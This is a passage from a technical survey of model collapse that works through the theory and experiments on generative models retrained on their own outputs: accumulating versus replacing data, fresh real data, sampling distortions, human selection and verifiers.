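For 100 variables, 1,000 samples per round and σ = 1, the first model's error is 0.11. When data accumulate, the error never exceeds 0.18 in any round. When new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of fits, t, and reaches 5.6 after fifty fits.

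Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which alone could explain the advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a developer who discards the old data but draws t times n fakes from the latest model, matching the size of the accumulated pool. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which grows logarithmically, as it does for a mean with sample sizes proportional to t. So at equal size, keeping old samples is better than generating new ones, because the old samples come from models with less inherited error.

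The language experiments used small models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data were machine-made here too. In every round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. The table gives the loss per token on held-out original stories.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement | Fourth model, replacement with a set as large as the accumulated one |
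|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

A temperature of 0.3 makes a model strongly favour its most likely words. When old data were replaced each round, the small GPT-2's loss rose by the tenth round to 2.91 at normal temperature and to 9.85 at 0.3.

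The loss fell under accumulation, although the theory predicts that the excess error rises by 42% by the fourth fit. This is probably because each model made a single pass through its training set, so the fourth model took four times as many training steps as the first. The experiment is good evidence that accumulation keeps the loss from blowing up over a few rounds, but poor evidence that training a model on its own samples improves it.

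The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. A diffusion model of the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, first trained on 40,000 examples, kept a roughly constant test loss over eight rounds of accumulation. Under replacement, most of the deterioration came in the first round of fakes. The face experiments used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Replacement eventually reduced its output to a single kind of face. Accumulation slowed the damage a lot, but the test error still rose, and glasses and accessories became rare in the generated faces.

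Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by other researchers in which an image generator deteriorated quickly even though old data were kept. That seemed to happen only when each round added twice as many fakes as there were samples in the existing pool. Sampling error can't be the cause, because the formula for the mean gives a factor of only 1.33 for batches that large. A more plausible explanation is errors that each model repeats in the same direction, which the derivation above leaves out.

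### A fixed training budget

A practical drawback of accumulation is that each model trains on more data than the one before. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares replacement and accumulation with a third method, in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random subset of fixed size.

For bell curves they have an exact result. Suppose the developer estimates both the mean and the variance from an accumulating pool. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nt²) in round t. The product of all these factors is

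sin(π/√n)/(π/√n),

which is 0.84 for n = 10 and 0.984 for n = 100. The model keeps most of its spread, whereas under replacement the variance tends to zero. The expected squared error of the mean tends to σ² times one minus this product. For large n that is π²/6 times σ²/n, the same limit as before.

Kazdan and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 2, a family of Google language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from an instruction-following dataset. The test loss rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. They got similar results with kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of probability on every sample. Accumulated fakes sometimes lowered the loss of these estimates by filling gaps between real samples, but with the simplest choice of bump width, the loss could keep growing very slowly.

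They tested the fixed budget in five settings, including regression and language models trained on TinyStories. Test loss under the fixed budget was between those of the other two schemes and usually levelled off. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, had simulated the same scheme over 100 rounds and couldn't tell whether the error converges or keeps growing slowly.

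When the model estimates a mean, the subset's average differs from the pool's average by an extra error with variance (σ²/n)(1 − 1/t). The next batch of fakes inherits this error, but, like the batch's own sampling error, it is divided by the number of batches when it enters the pool. The sum over all rounds is again finite, and the variance of the estimate levels off at (π²/2 − 2)σ²/n, 2.93 times that of the first model. By round 100, only about 1% of a model's training samples are real, but its squared error is still less than three times the first model's.

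Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of real samples or their share matters more. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on many mixtures of real examples and fakes from a single generator. The number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, while their share alone explained 34%. Adding around a thousand fakes helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but when there were more, adding fakes almost always hurt. This matches the break-even rule for an outside generator. The generator had learned from the instruction dataset itself, presumably from far more examples than the smallest mixtures contained, so its fakes could supply information that those mixtures lacked.

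### How general the factor is

Dey and Donoho prove that the factor has the same limit, π²/6, for many estimators besides the mean and linear regression, including the median, logistic regression and maximum likelihood in exponential families. The mean and linear regression are both averages of the data. With large samples, the other estimators behave like averages too, because their error is close to the mean of one small contribution per sample. Each batch then adds its error divided by t, as before, which gives the same limit.

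Efficiency here is the share of the original real samples that would be enough to train an equally accurate model. When old data are kept, the latest model's efficiency stays at or above 6/π², or about 61%, however many rounds go by. When each round's samples replace the old data, the efficiency after t fits is 1/t, which tends to zero.

Their theorem fixes the number of rounds and then lets n grow, so the real share 1/t stays constant while the samples become unlimited. That leaves open what happens when n is moderate and the rounds are many. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a bound for finite samples. Suppose a model has d parameters, and the developer accepts a failure probability of δ. If the number of samples per round satisfies

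n ≥ c·(1 + log T)²·(log(7dT/δ))²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the parameters of model T are within C·√(log(4d/δ)/n) of the truth. The constants c and C depend on the model family. Since the requirement involves only logarithms of T, the number of rounds may grow faster than any power of n, and the real share may become tiny.

The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it approaches the target as the batch size n grows. The error ε_1 remains if n is fixed and only the number of rounds increases.

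The theorem requires the log-likelihood to be smooth in the parameters and to have positive curvature near their true values. Barzilai and Shamir consider these conditions roughly realistic for neural networks. But for large networks, the curvature condition is as doubtful here as it is in the stability theorem of Bertrand and co-authors.

Some condition is necessary, though, and Barzilai and Shamir show this with a family of models that learns well from real data but can collapse in the second round of accumulation. The target is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which the family matches when its parameter a is zero. As a rises, the model moves a probability of a/2 to the interval from 2 to 3, with half of that in a spike that narrows extremely fast. The largest of n real samples is always slightly below 1, so the first fit is nearly perfect but has a value of a around 1/(2n). In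 about one run in five, at least one of the n fakes drawn from this fit is between 2 and 3. Maximum likelihood can then raise the likelihood enormously by placing a very narrow spike on that point, which requires a much larger a. The second model ends up far from the target even though half of its training data are real.

The family in this example must be chosen to suit n. A more elaborate family works for every n, and the model collapses after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as log log n. Both families are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that such a failure is possible when small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the distribution. Still, the examples show that keeping old data does not always prevent collapse.

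### Fresh real data in an unlabelled pool

So far, the only real data came in round 1. Turgeman and Tirer analyze the case where new real samples keep arriving along with generated ones, for a Gaussian in any number of dimensions. The developer starts with n_r real samples. In round t, a batch of n_t new samples arrives, each drawn from the latest model with probability φ_t and from the target otherwise. The developer adds the batch to the pool and refits the mean and covariance to the whole pool.

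Let b_t be the batch's share of the enlarged pool, and let e be the error of the current mean. The old samples average to the current estimate and so carry the error e. In the batch, the fakes carry e as well, while the real samples carry none. The new error is

(1 − b_t)·e + b_t·φ_t·e + b_t·ε_t = [1 − (1 − φ_t)·b_t]·e + b_t·ε_t.

Each round thus removes a fraction (1 − φ_t)b_t of the existing error, which is the fresh real samples' share of the whole pool. The product of the factors in square brackets tends to zero exactly when these fractions add up to infinity. The new sampling errors do not change this condition, because their variances add up to at most σ²/n_r over all rounds, whatever the batch sizes. Hence the estimate converges to the target if and only if

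Σ (1 − φ_t)·b_t = ∞.

Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean, the covariance and the fitted distribution (in squared Wasserstein-2 distance) each converge if and only if this condition holds.

Any constant fake share below 1 satisfies the condition, so even 1% of real data in each batch is enough in the long run. The real share can also shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough. With equal batches, b_t is about 1/t, and the condition becomes Σ (1 − φ_t)/t = ∞. A real share that falls like 1/log t satisfies this, but one that falls like 1/√t does not, even though the total number of real samples still grows without limit. A developer who could pick out those real samples would learn the target from them, but in the unlabelled pool they arrive too slowly compared with the fakes.

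Even when the real share passes the test, the old error can fade very slowly. If the real share at round t is 1/log t, the old error also shrinks like 1/log t, so it only halves between round one thousand and round one million.

Simulations in four dimensions, with 20 initial samples, batches of 10 and 100,000 rounds, agreed with the condition. The errors levelled off above zero for real shares of 1/t and 1/√t, and kept decreasing for the shares that fell more slowly.

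### The change of rate at one half

With a constant φ and equal batches, the same recursion gives the speed of convergence. Round s multiplies the old error by about 1 − (1 − φ)/s. The product of these factors over t rounds behaves like t^(−(1−φ)), so the squared error left from round 1 shrinks like

t^(−2(1−φ)).

The sampling error from round s has a variance of order 1/s² when it enters. By round t it has shrunk by (s/t)^(2(1−φ)). Adding up all rounds gives

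t^(−2(1−φ)) · Σ s^(−2φ).

If φ is above 1/2, the sum stays finite as t grows, and the squared error falls like t^(−2(1−φ)). If φ is below 1/2, the sum grows like t^(1−2φ), and the product is of order 1/t, the usual rate for real data. At exactly 1/2 the sum grows like log t. The pool size N is proportional to t, which gives these rates:

| φ | Squared error falls like | Growth of the pool needed to halve it |
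|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/N | 2 times |
| 0.5 | (log N)/N | slightly more than 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.99 | 1/N^0.02 | about 10^15 times |

At φ = 0.99 the estimate is consistent, but no developer would see the improvement in practice. At high fake shares, the error rises before it falls. With equal and fairly large batches, the second model is worse than the first whenever φ is above about 0.73. In the simulations, the error peaked at 25% above its starting value for φ = 0.9 and 62% above for φ = 0.99. The theorem on rates covers only the mean, but the simulated covariance followed the same pattern.

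### What perfect detection would gain

Turgeman and Tirer measure how much a developer would gain by recognising and discarding every fake. They divide the number of real samples in the pool by the number of real samples that would give the same accuracy as the whole mixed pool.

When the generated share φ is below 1/2, the mixed pool's squared error exceeds that of its real samples alone by a limited factor. The recursion gives an error of about σ²/((1 − 2φ)N) for the mixed pool and σ²/((1 − φ)N) for the real samples, so the ratio approaches (1 − φ)/(1 − 2φ), which is 1.5 at φ = 0.25 and 3 at φ = 0.4. Above 1/2, the ratio grows without limit, like N^(2φ−1). In the simulated setting, with a pool of a million samples and φ = 0.9, it reached about a thousand, so a pool containing about 100,000 real samples was about as accurate as 100 real samples alone.

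Discarding the fakes made the estimate worse when new data replaced the old. Here the old real samples are still in the pool, and the fakes only repeat the sampling errors in those real samples.

The gain from detection is smaller again when almost all samples are fake. At φ = 0.99 there are few real samples to find, and at φ = 1 there are only the original ones, so the gain is at most 2. Detection helps most when fakes are the majority but a useful number of real samples still arrives. The calculation assumes a perfect detector, which Turgeman and Tirer call unrealistic.

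### The CIFAR-10 test

They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 to see whether this also holds for a neural network. The first model was trained on 5,000 real images. Each of the eight later rounds added 5,000 more images, and the latest model generated a fixed share of them. Training treated all images alike. The table gives the FID on test images, where lower is better.

| φ | 5,000 images | 15,000 images | 45,000 images | Real images of the final pool alone |
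|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | 33.8 | 27.0 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 33.8 | – | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Much of this fits the theory. Every model trained with fresh real data improved on the first model, and the model trained without fresh real data got worse by smaller and smaller amounts. Removing the fakes would have lowered the FID by about 3 points at φ = 0.25 and by more than 13 at φ = 0.75.

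The results differ from the theory at φ = 0.75, where the FID stopped improving after the first few rounds. In theory, the error should still fall to zero, only more slowly. Turgeman and Tirer acknowledge this gap and suggest that their simple training procedure and small model may be responsible. However, from the fourth round on, and only at φ = 0.75, they continued training the previous network at a lower learning rate instead of starting afresh, so the stall coincides with a change of method. A flaw that the generator adds anew in every round could also cause the stall. With one run per setting, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

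### How fast the real share may vanish

Published results on vanishing real data make different assumptions about what happens to old data and how the sample sizes grow, so they can seem to conflict. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the real share fails in the long run, while *From Collapse to Improvement* and Turgeman and Tirer prove that it can succeed. The table shows whether the error tends to zero for three rates at which the real share of new data might fall.

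| Scheme | 1/log t | 1/√t | 1/t | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, fixed sample size | no | no | no | *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* |
| Replacement, sample size growing like t² | yes | yes | yes | *From Collapse to Improvement* |
| Accumulation, equal batches | yes | no | no | Turgeman and Tirer |
| Accumulation, batches growing like t² | yes | no | no | the condition of Turgeman and Tirer |
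| Accumulation, pool doubling every round | yes | yes | yes | the condition of Turgeman and Tirer |

All five rows follow from one recursion, in which each round multiplies the old error by 1 − (1 − φ_t)b_t and adds new sampling error with a variance of about b_t²σ²/n_t. Under replacement, b_t is 1, so old errors fade at all three rates. New sampling errors still accumulate as the real share shrinks if the sample size is fixed, but not if it grows.

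When data accumulate, the new errors are harmless, but old errors fade more slowly because each new batch is only a small share, b_t, of the pool. Growing the batches like t² hardly helps, since b_t is then about 3/t instead of the 1/t for batches of constant size. Only batches that grow in proportion to the pool, such as by doubling each time, keep b_t from shrinking.

When the real share is 1/t and batches grow like t², a developer can reach the target by discarding old data but not by keeping everything, because the old fakes in the pool outweigh the real samples that arrive later.

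## Distortions that repeat in every round

A model that retrains partly on its own output returns to the target if each round reproduces its training distribution exactly. In practice, a sampler may blur its images or favour likely words, and users may share only the outputs they like. If such a distortion acts in the same direction every round, the model settles away from the target, where the distortion balances the pull of the real data, even with unlimited samples.

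A bell curve shows how this works. Sampling at temperature T means raising the density to the power 1/T and rescaling it. For a bell curve, the result is another bell curve with T times the variance, an example that Goyal and Yadav (2026) use in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* Suppose the target has mean 0 and variance σ², and the developer fits a single bell curve in each round to real samples and to fakes drawn at temperature T. If the current model has variance v, the next one has variance

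(1 − φ)σ² + φTv.

Setting this equal to v gives the long-run variance

v = σ²/(1 + λ(1 − T)),

where λ is again the number of fakes per real sample. The share of the target's variance that survives is:

| φ | λ | T = 0.99 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | – | 0% | 0% |

When the sampler introduces a distortion in every round, φ affects both how fast the model settles and where it settles. The endpoint depends on the product of λ and the loss per round. A sampler that loses 1% of the variance per round does little harm at one fake per real sample, but at 99 fakes per real sample the model eventually loses half the variance.

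Keeping old data slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Suppose the only real data are those of round 1 and each later round adds an equally large batch of fakes at T = 0.9. Round t then multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.1/t, so losing half the variance takes about 1,500 rounds, compared with seven if each batch replaced the last. Sampling errors stay bounded under accumulation, but the effect of a repeated distortion shrinks only like 1/t from round to round, so its sum grows without limit.

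### Diffusion models that stop early

Diffusion models have a distortion of this kind that remains even if the network learns perfectly. Training starts from a process that gradually destroys data. After time s, a data point x has become

e^(−s/2)·x + √(1 − e^(−s))·z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. At s = 0.1, the point has kept 95% of its size and gained noise with variance 0.095. After a long time only noise is left. The network learns the score, which is the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and uses the score to run the process backwards.

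A diffusion sampler would ideally run back to time zero, but the score can become extremely steep and hard to estimate there. Samplers therefore stop at a small positive time t₀, which leaves a little noise in the output. Khelifa and colleagues ask what effect stopping early has when it happens in every round.

Write U[s]p for the distribution p after smoothing for time s. With perfect learning, each round turns the training mixture into a smoothed copy of itself:

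p(t+1) = U[t₀]((1 − φ)p* + φp(t)).

Smoothing acts on each part of a mixture separately, and smoothing for time s and then for time s′ is the same as smoothing once for s + s′. At the fixed point, p therefore satisfies

p = (1 − φ)U[t₀]p* + φU[t₀]p.

Replacing the p on the right by the whole right-hand side gives a term (1 − φ)φU[2t₀]p*, and repeating the step gives

p = (1 − φ) Σ φ^k U[(k + 1)t₀]p*, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

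Each weight is the share of the model's output that traces back to real data after a given number of passes through the sampler. A fraction 1 − φ comes from real data that passed through once, a fraction (1 − φ)φ from real data that passed through twice, and so on. The average number of passes is 1/(1 − φ), which is 2 at φ = 0.5 and 10 at φ = 0.9.

As φ tends to 0, only the first term remains, and the model learns the target smoothed once. As φ tends to 1, the limit becomes the standard Gaussian, which is pure noise. For values of φ in between, the limit differs from the target unless the target is itself the standard Gaussian. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that each round multiplies the Wasserstein-2 distance to the limit by at most √φ·e^(−t₀/2).

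### Which features fade

Early stopping weakens some features of the data more than others. Khelifa and colleagues measure features with Hermite polynomials. In one dimension, the first four are x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3, up to scaling. Their averages describe the mean, the spread, the asymmetry and, roughly, the weight of the tails, and all of these averages are zero for a standard Gaussian. Smoothing for time s multiplies an average of degree j by e^(−js/2). Adding up the terms of the limit multiplies it by

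(1 − φ)e^(−jt₀/2) / (1 − φe^(−jt₀/2)).

For t₀ = 0.1, the factors are:

| Degree j | φ near 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The model loses fine structure first. When the stopping time t₀ is small, the fraction lost is roughly jt₀/(2(1 − φ)), where 1 − φ is the real share, so halving the real share increases the loss about as much as doubling the stopping time.

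Repeated smoothing can merge separate modes, as it does for the earlier target with humps at −2 and 2, each with variance 1. By a formula in the paper, a smoothed copy of this target has two humps only while the total smoothing time is below log 4, or about 1.39. With t₀ = 0.1, the two humps remain for up to 13 passes through the sampler. Almost none of the model's output has been through more than 13 passes at φ = 0.5, but about a quarter has at φ = 0.9, and this quarter fills the gap between the humps.

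Smoothing sometimes makes the tails heavier rather than thinner. If the target is a bell curve with a variance other than 1, the limit is a mixture of bell curves with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single bell curve with the same overall variance.

### Shrinking the stopping time

More real data reduce this bias but cannot remove it. Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping the backward process a little later in each round, so that the stopping time t₀ shrinks. They prove that if t₀ tends to zero, however slowly, the model converges to the target at any constant fake share below 1. New real data dilute the smoothing from earlier rounds, so in the long run only the recent stopping times matter. If t₀ shrinks only to a positive value, the model has the same limit as if the developer had used that value in every round.

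In a 50-round experiment on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with exact scores, a constant stopping time of 0.5 left a permanent error, while a stopping time that decreased to 0.2 left a smaller error. With stopping times proportional to 1/t or 1/t², the error kept falling toward zero, but more slowly when the fake share was higher.

The proof assumes perfect scores, but scores are hardest to learn near time zero. In d dimensions, the average squared length of the score at time s can be as large as d/(1 − e^(−s)), or about d/s for small s. This average stays bounded if the target distribution is smooth enough, but a distribution concentrated on a thin surface within the space of all possible images may not be. The developer may then have to keep the stopping time above some minimum. Generated samples from earlier rounds have already been smoothed, but this helps only partly because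 each round also adds unsmoothed real data.

### Learning errors and the CIFAR-10 test

Real networks also make errors in learning the score, and samplers approximate the backward process in a finite number of steps. Suppose these errors together move the output of each round by a Wasserstein-2 distance of at most δ. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the model still ends up within

δ/(1 − √φ·e^(−t₀/2))

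of the ideal limit. For very small t₀, this is 1.5δ at φ = 0.1, 3.4δ at φ = 0.5 and 19δ at φ = 0.9. The model remains stable at every fake share below 1, but stability at a high fake share permits a large error.

The CIFAR-10 test used eight rounds at each of five fake shares between 0.1 and 0.9, with new real and generated images in each training set and t₀ = 0.001. At a fake share of φ = 0.9, the FID between each round's images and the limiting distribution for that share fell from about 33 after one round to about 5 after eight. At lower shares, the FID to the corresponding limit fell faster and ended near the same value. These results support the predictions that the generated distribution converges and that it does so faster at lower fake shares.

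The images also lost fine detail. Khelifa and colleagues measured the energy in the highest spatial frequencies, which carry sharp edges and textures. After eight rounds, about half of it was gone at φ = 0.9, compared with less than 15% at φ = 0.1. The researchers attribute the loss to the learned sampler, whose smoothing builds up over the rounds. Early stopping cannot be the cause, because it leaves noise in the image, and noise adds high-frequency energy. Its effect at t₀ = 0.001 is also small. By the formula above, it removes only about 2% of a degree-4 feature at φ = 0.9.

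A simple version of the same recursion fits this explanation. If the sampler removed 12% of the high-frequency energy from whatever it learned, the loss would be 13% at φ = 0.1 and 49% after eight rounds at φ = 0.9, rising toward 58% with further rounds. The closed formula therefore describes a distortion that was minor in this experiment, while a larger, unintended one seems to have accumulated in the same way.

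### Temperature and guidance

Other distortions are deliberate. Developers often lower the temperature of a language model to get more reliable text. For diffusion models, they use guidance, which pushes each step toward images that are typical of the requested label. Both methods improve the average sample but reduce variety.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that assigns probabilities to a finite list of outputs and whose training data accumulate from round to round. At temperature 1, the probabilities drift only by a limited amount if the training errors have no systematic direction. Below 1, the model ends up producing only a few outputs, usually just one if it learns accurately. Above 1, some outputs may disappear and the rest become equally common. The original frequencies are eventually lost at any temperature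 other than 1, however close, but the loss is slow. At T = 0.9, the accumulated data have to grow about 500-fold to double a slight imbalance between two outputs.

Marchi and colleagues show that a small inflow of outside data doesn't change this result. A coin example shows how much real data is needed in one case. Suppose the target is a fair coin and a share φ of the tosses in each round comes from the latest model at temperature T. A small error in the model's probability of heads is multiplied by φ/T per round. The error dies out if φ is below T, but if φ is above T, it grows until the real tosses stop it. In this example, a slightly higher fake share can therefore turn a harmless distortion into a large one. At T = 0.7 and φ = 0.8, the model ends up with 81% heads or 81% tails, depending on the direction of the first error.

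Developers who generate their own training data can avoid this bias by sampling at temperature 1. They can't do this with fakes collected from the web, which people generated at whatever settings produced attractive results.

A method called NEON is meant to reverse the effect of sharpened sampling without new real data. The developer briefly fine-tunes a model on its own samples, then moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the change that fine-tuning made. Goyal and Yadav show that this does not always improve the model. In the bell curve example, fine-tuning on sharpened samples narrows the model and reversal widens it. Widening helps only if the model is narrower than the target, as it is when it has settled at the narrowed fixed point.

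Better samples do not prove that the model has improved. Suppose the target and the model both have variance 1, and the sampler runs at T = 0.9. Widening the model to a variance of 1/0.9 (about 1.11) makes the samples match the target exactly, but the model no longer matches it.

### The MAD study of 2023

The effect of biased sampling on retraining was already a main subject of *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder and alludes to mad cow disease. The study compared three of the schemes described earlier: fakes only (its "fully synthetic loop"), a fixed real set plus fakes (the "synthetic augmentation loop") and fresh real data plus fakes (the "fresh data loop").

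Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. Even with unbiased sampling, FID rose in the fully synthetic loop while precision and recall fell. The faces also developed a cross-hatched pattern, possibly a trace of the network's architecture, that became stronger in each round.

The researchers then biased the sampling toward typical images, by truncating the GAN's random inputs and by guiding the diffusion model. Precision now rose, but recall fell faster than before, and FID still got worse. After ten rounds, the digits generated without this bias were illegible, while those generated with it were still realistic but had almost no variety. A developer who checked only the quality of individual images would have preferred a model with biased sampling and missed the loss of variety.

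Keeping the real faces slowed the deterioration, and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays it. The pool of fakes in this GAN experiment also grew every round, so the fake share kept rising. The same distortion can do more harm when the fake share rises than when it stays constant.

The fresh data loop gave better results. In simulations with bell curves (100 real samples and 900 fakes per round) and in an experiment with digits (2,000 real and 2,000 fake per round), the final error did not depend on how much data the first model had. In the bell curve simulations, fakes always appeared to help when sampling was unbiased, which agrees with the later formula for replacement with fresh data. When sampling was biased, they helped only up to a certain number per round. That limit levelled off as the number of real samples increased, and was lower when the bias was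 stronger.

The levelling off occurs because fakes reduce noise but add bias. When the number of real samples per round, n_r, is large, adding fakes lowers the squared sampling error by an amount proportional to λ/n_r. It also adds a squared bias proportional to λ²(1 − T)², where T is the factor by which biased sampling multiplies the variance. The reduction and the added squared bias are equal when the number of fakes, λn_r, is some constant divided by (1 − T)². This number doesn't depend on n_r, so a developer who collects ten times more real samples can't use ten times more biased fakes.

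### Selection by preference

People also distort the distribution by selecting among generated samples. The image service Midjourney offers several versions of each picture, and users enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, consists of such enlarged images. This distortion may be what the developer wants, because a useful model should produce good images more often than mediocre ones.

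Ferbach and colleagues model this choice with a reward r(x) for each sample. The model generates K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). If the next model trains only on the chosen samples and K is large, then

p(t+1) is proportional to p(t)·e^(r(x)).

Over t rounds, selection multiplies the initial probabilities by e^(t·r(x)) and rescales them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to adapt models to people's preferences, has an optimum of the same form. The two match when its penalty for departing from the original model has strength 1/t, so each further round of selection has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

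Suppose 10% of images are of a kind whose reward is 1 higher than that of the rest. Their odds grow by a factor of e, or 2.72, per round, and after five rounds they make up 94% of the output. For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(r(x)) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^(r(x)))/e^(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The process stops only when all outputs have the same reward. If the initial model gives the top-reward samples positive probability, the limit is the initial distribution restricted to those samples.

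They illustrated this on CIFAR-10 with a flow model, a relative of diffusion models. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image shows a plane, the model eventually produced only planes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward favours no class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated images diverged. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes a similar loss of diversity in handwritten digits when only high-quality images were kept for the next round.

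Real data prevent selection from reaching this extreme. In the large-K example, with the original mix of images supplied in every round, the favoured kind settles at 12% for φ = 0.1, 34% for φ = 0.5 and 86% for φ = 0.9. As with an outside generator, the frequency of each kind of image stays at or above 1 − φ times its original value under any selection rule, so no kind disappears, as long as samples are unlimited and learning is perfect.

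There is also a ceiling. Selection among K candidates can make a kind of sample at most K times as common. If no kind is more than M times as common as in the real data, the next round's factor is at most (1 − φ) + φKM. For φ below 1/K, this keeps the factor below

(1 − φ)/(1 − φK)

in every round. With four candidates and φ = 0.1, for example, no kind can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the real data. The logarithm of this factor is the bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove for the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with φ = 1/3, the average reward rose and levelled off while the class shares stayed nearly equal.

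*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the model to users with different tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* covers tastes that change as people get used to what models produce. In that setting, an item with an early advantage comes to dominate if all the data are selected fakes. The paper also gives an algorithm for choosing reference data that preserve desired attributes at low cost.

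### Verifiers and outside information

Selecting samples can add knowledge as well as preference, because a person or program that rejects wrong answers brings in information from outside the training loop. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a verifier may be useful even if it could not have generated the data.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed this for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the generator gets a fraction e of labels wrong, and the verifier keeps correct labels with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. After selection, correct labels outnumber wrong ones exactly when

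e < a/(a + b).

With unlimited data from a suitable family of distributions, a linear classifier trained on labels selected by a verifier provably matches the best possible classifier if the share of wrong labels before selection is below a threshold, and gives the opposite answers if the share is above it. The threshold is 50% without selection, and a verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. The switch is this abrupt because the data is unlimited. In simulations with limited data and a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected samples worked better than training on more, presumably because extra data reduced the noise but not the verifier's bias.

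In a harder test, a transformer (the network type behind language models) was trained on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. When the model generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% of the truth in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%.

New models trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the original generator. Selecting answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy, but an imperfect verifier was enough to beat the generator. The new models overtook it when a/(a + b) reached about 0.65, where a and b are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier keeps. A verifier that keeps every correct answer and just over half of the wrong ones meets this threshold.

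The choice of verifier mattered more in a test on news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a large collection of articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Selecting the generated summaries closest to the human ones worked best. A new model trained on the top eighth selected this way beat one trained on all the human summaries. But this verifier uses the human summaries, so much of the new information comes from real data.

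Selecting summaries with Llama 3 worked no better than selecting them at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Llama 2 did better when selecting from its own output, and the model trained on that selection surpassed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 picked articles that were easier to learn from, out of a larger set than it had trained on. The extra articles also added new information. A strong generator is therefore not always a good verifier. The threshold a/(a + b), which a developer can estimate before training, predicted the results better than the verifier's writing skill did.

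### When the verifier is biased

These results support the claim that selection can prevent collapse, but most verifiers make errors of their own, and those errors repeat in every round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines this case in linear regression. The developer estimates a parameter vector θ* from real data once, then retrains only on selected fakes. The verifier accepts a sample if its label is close enough to what the verifier's own rule, θ_c, predicts. The verifier's bias is Δ, the distance between θ_c and θ*.

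One round can reduce the error, because the verifier discards fakes that reflect the random errors of the first fit. Over many rounds, if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the estimate converges to θ_c, whatever the original real data were. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

Repeated selection can reduce the error at first and then increase it, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the first estimate has an expected squared error of 0.010, the verifier's bias is 0.2, and each round of selection moves the estimate a fifth of the way to θ_c, with unlimited fakes. The error is 0.008 after one round, 0.009 after two and 0.012 after three, and it tends to 0.040. A developer who tested only one round would report a 20% improvement, although further rounds would eventually raise the error to about four times its starting value.

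The long-run result is better than the first estimate only if the square of the verifier's bias, Δ², is smaller than the first estimate's expected squared error. To improve an estimate of a mean from real samples of variance 1, a verifier must have a bias below 0.1 if there are 100 samples, and below 0.01 if there are 10,000. A verifier, like an outside generator, can therefore help a developer with little real data and harm one with a lot.

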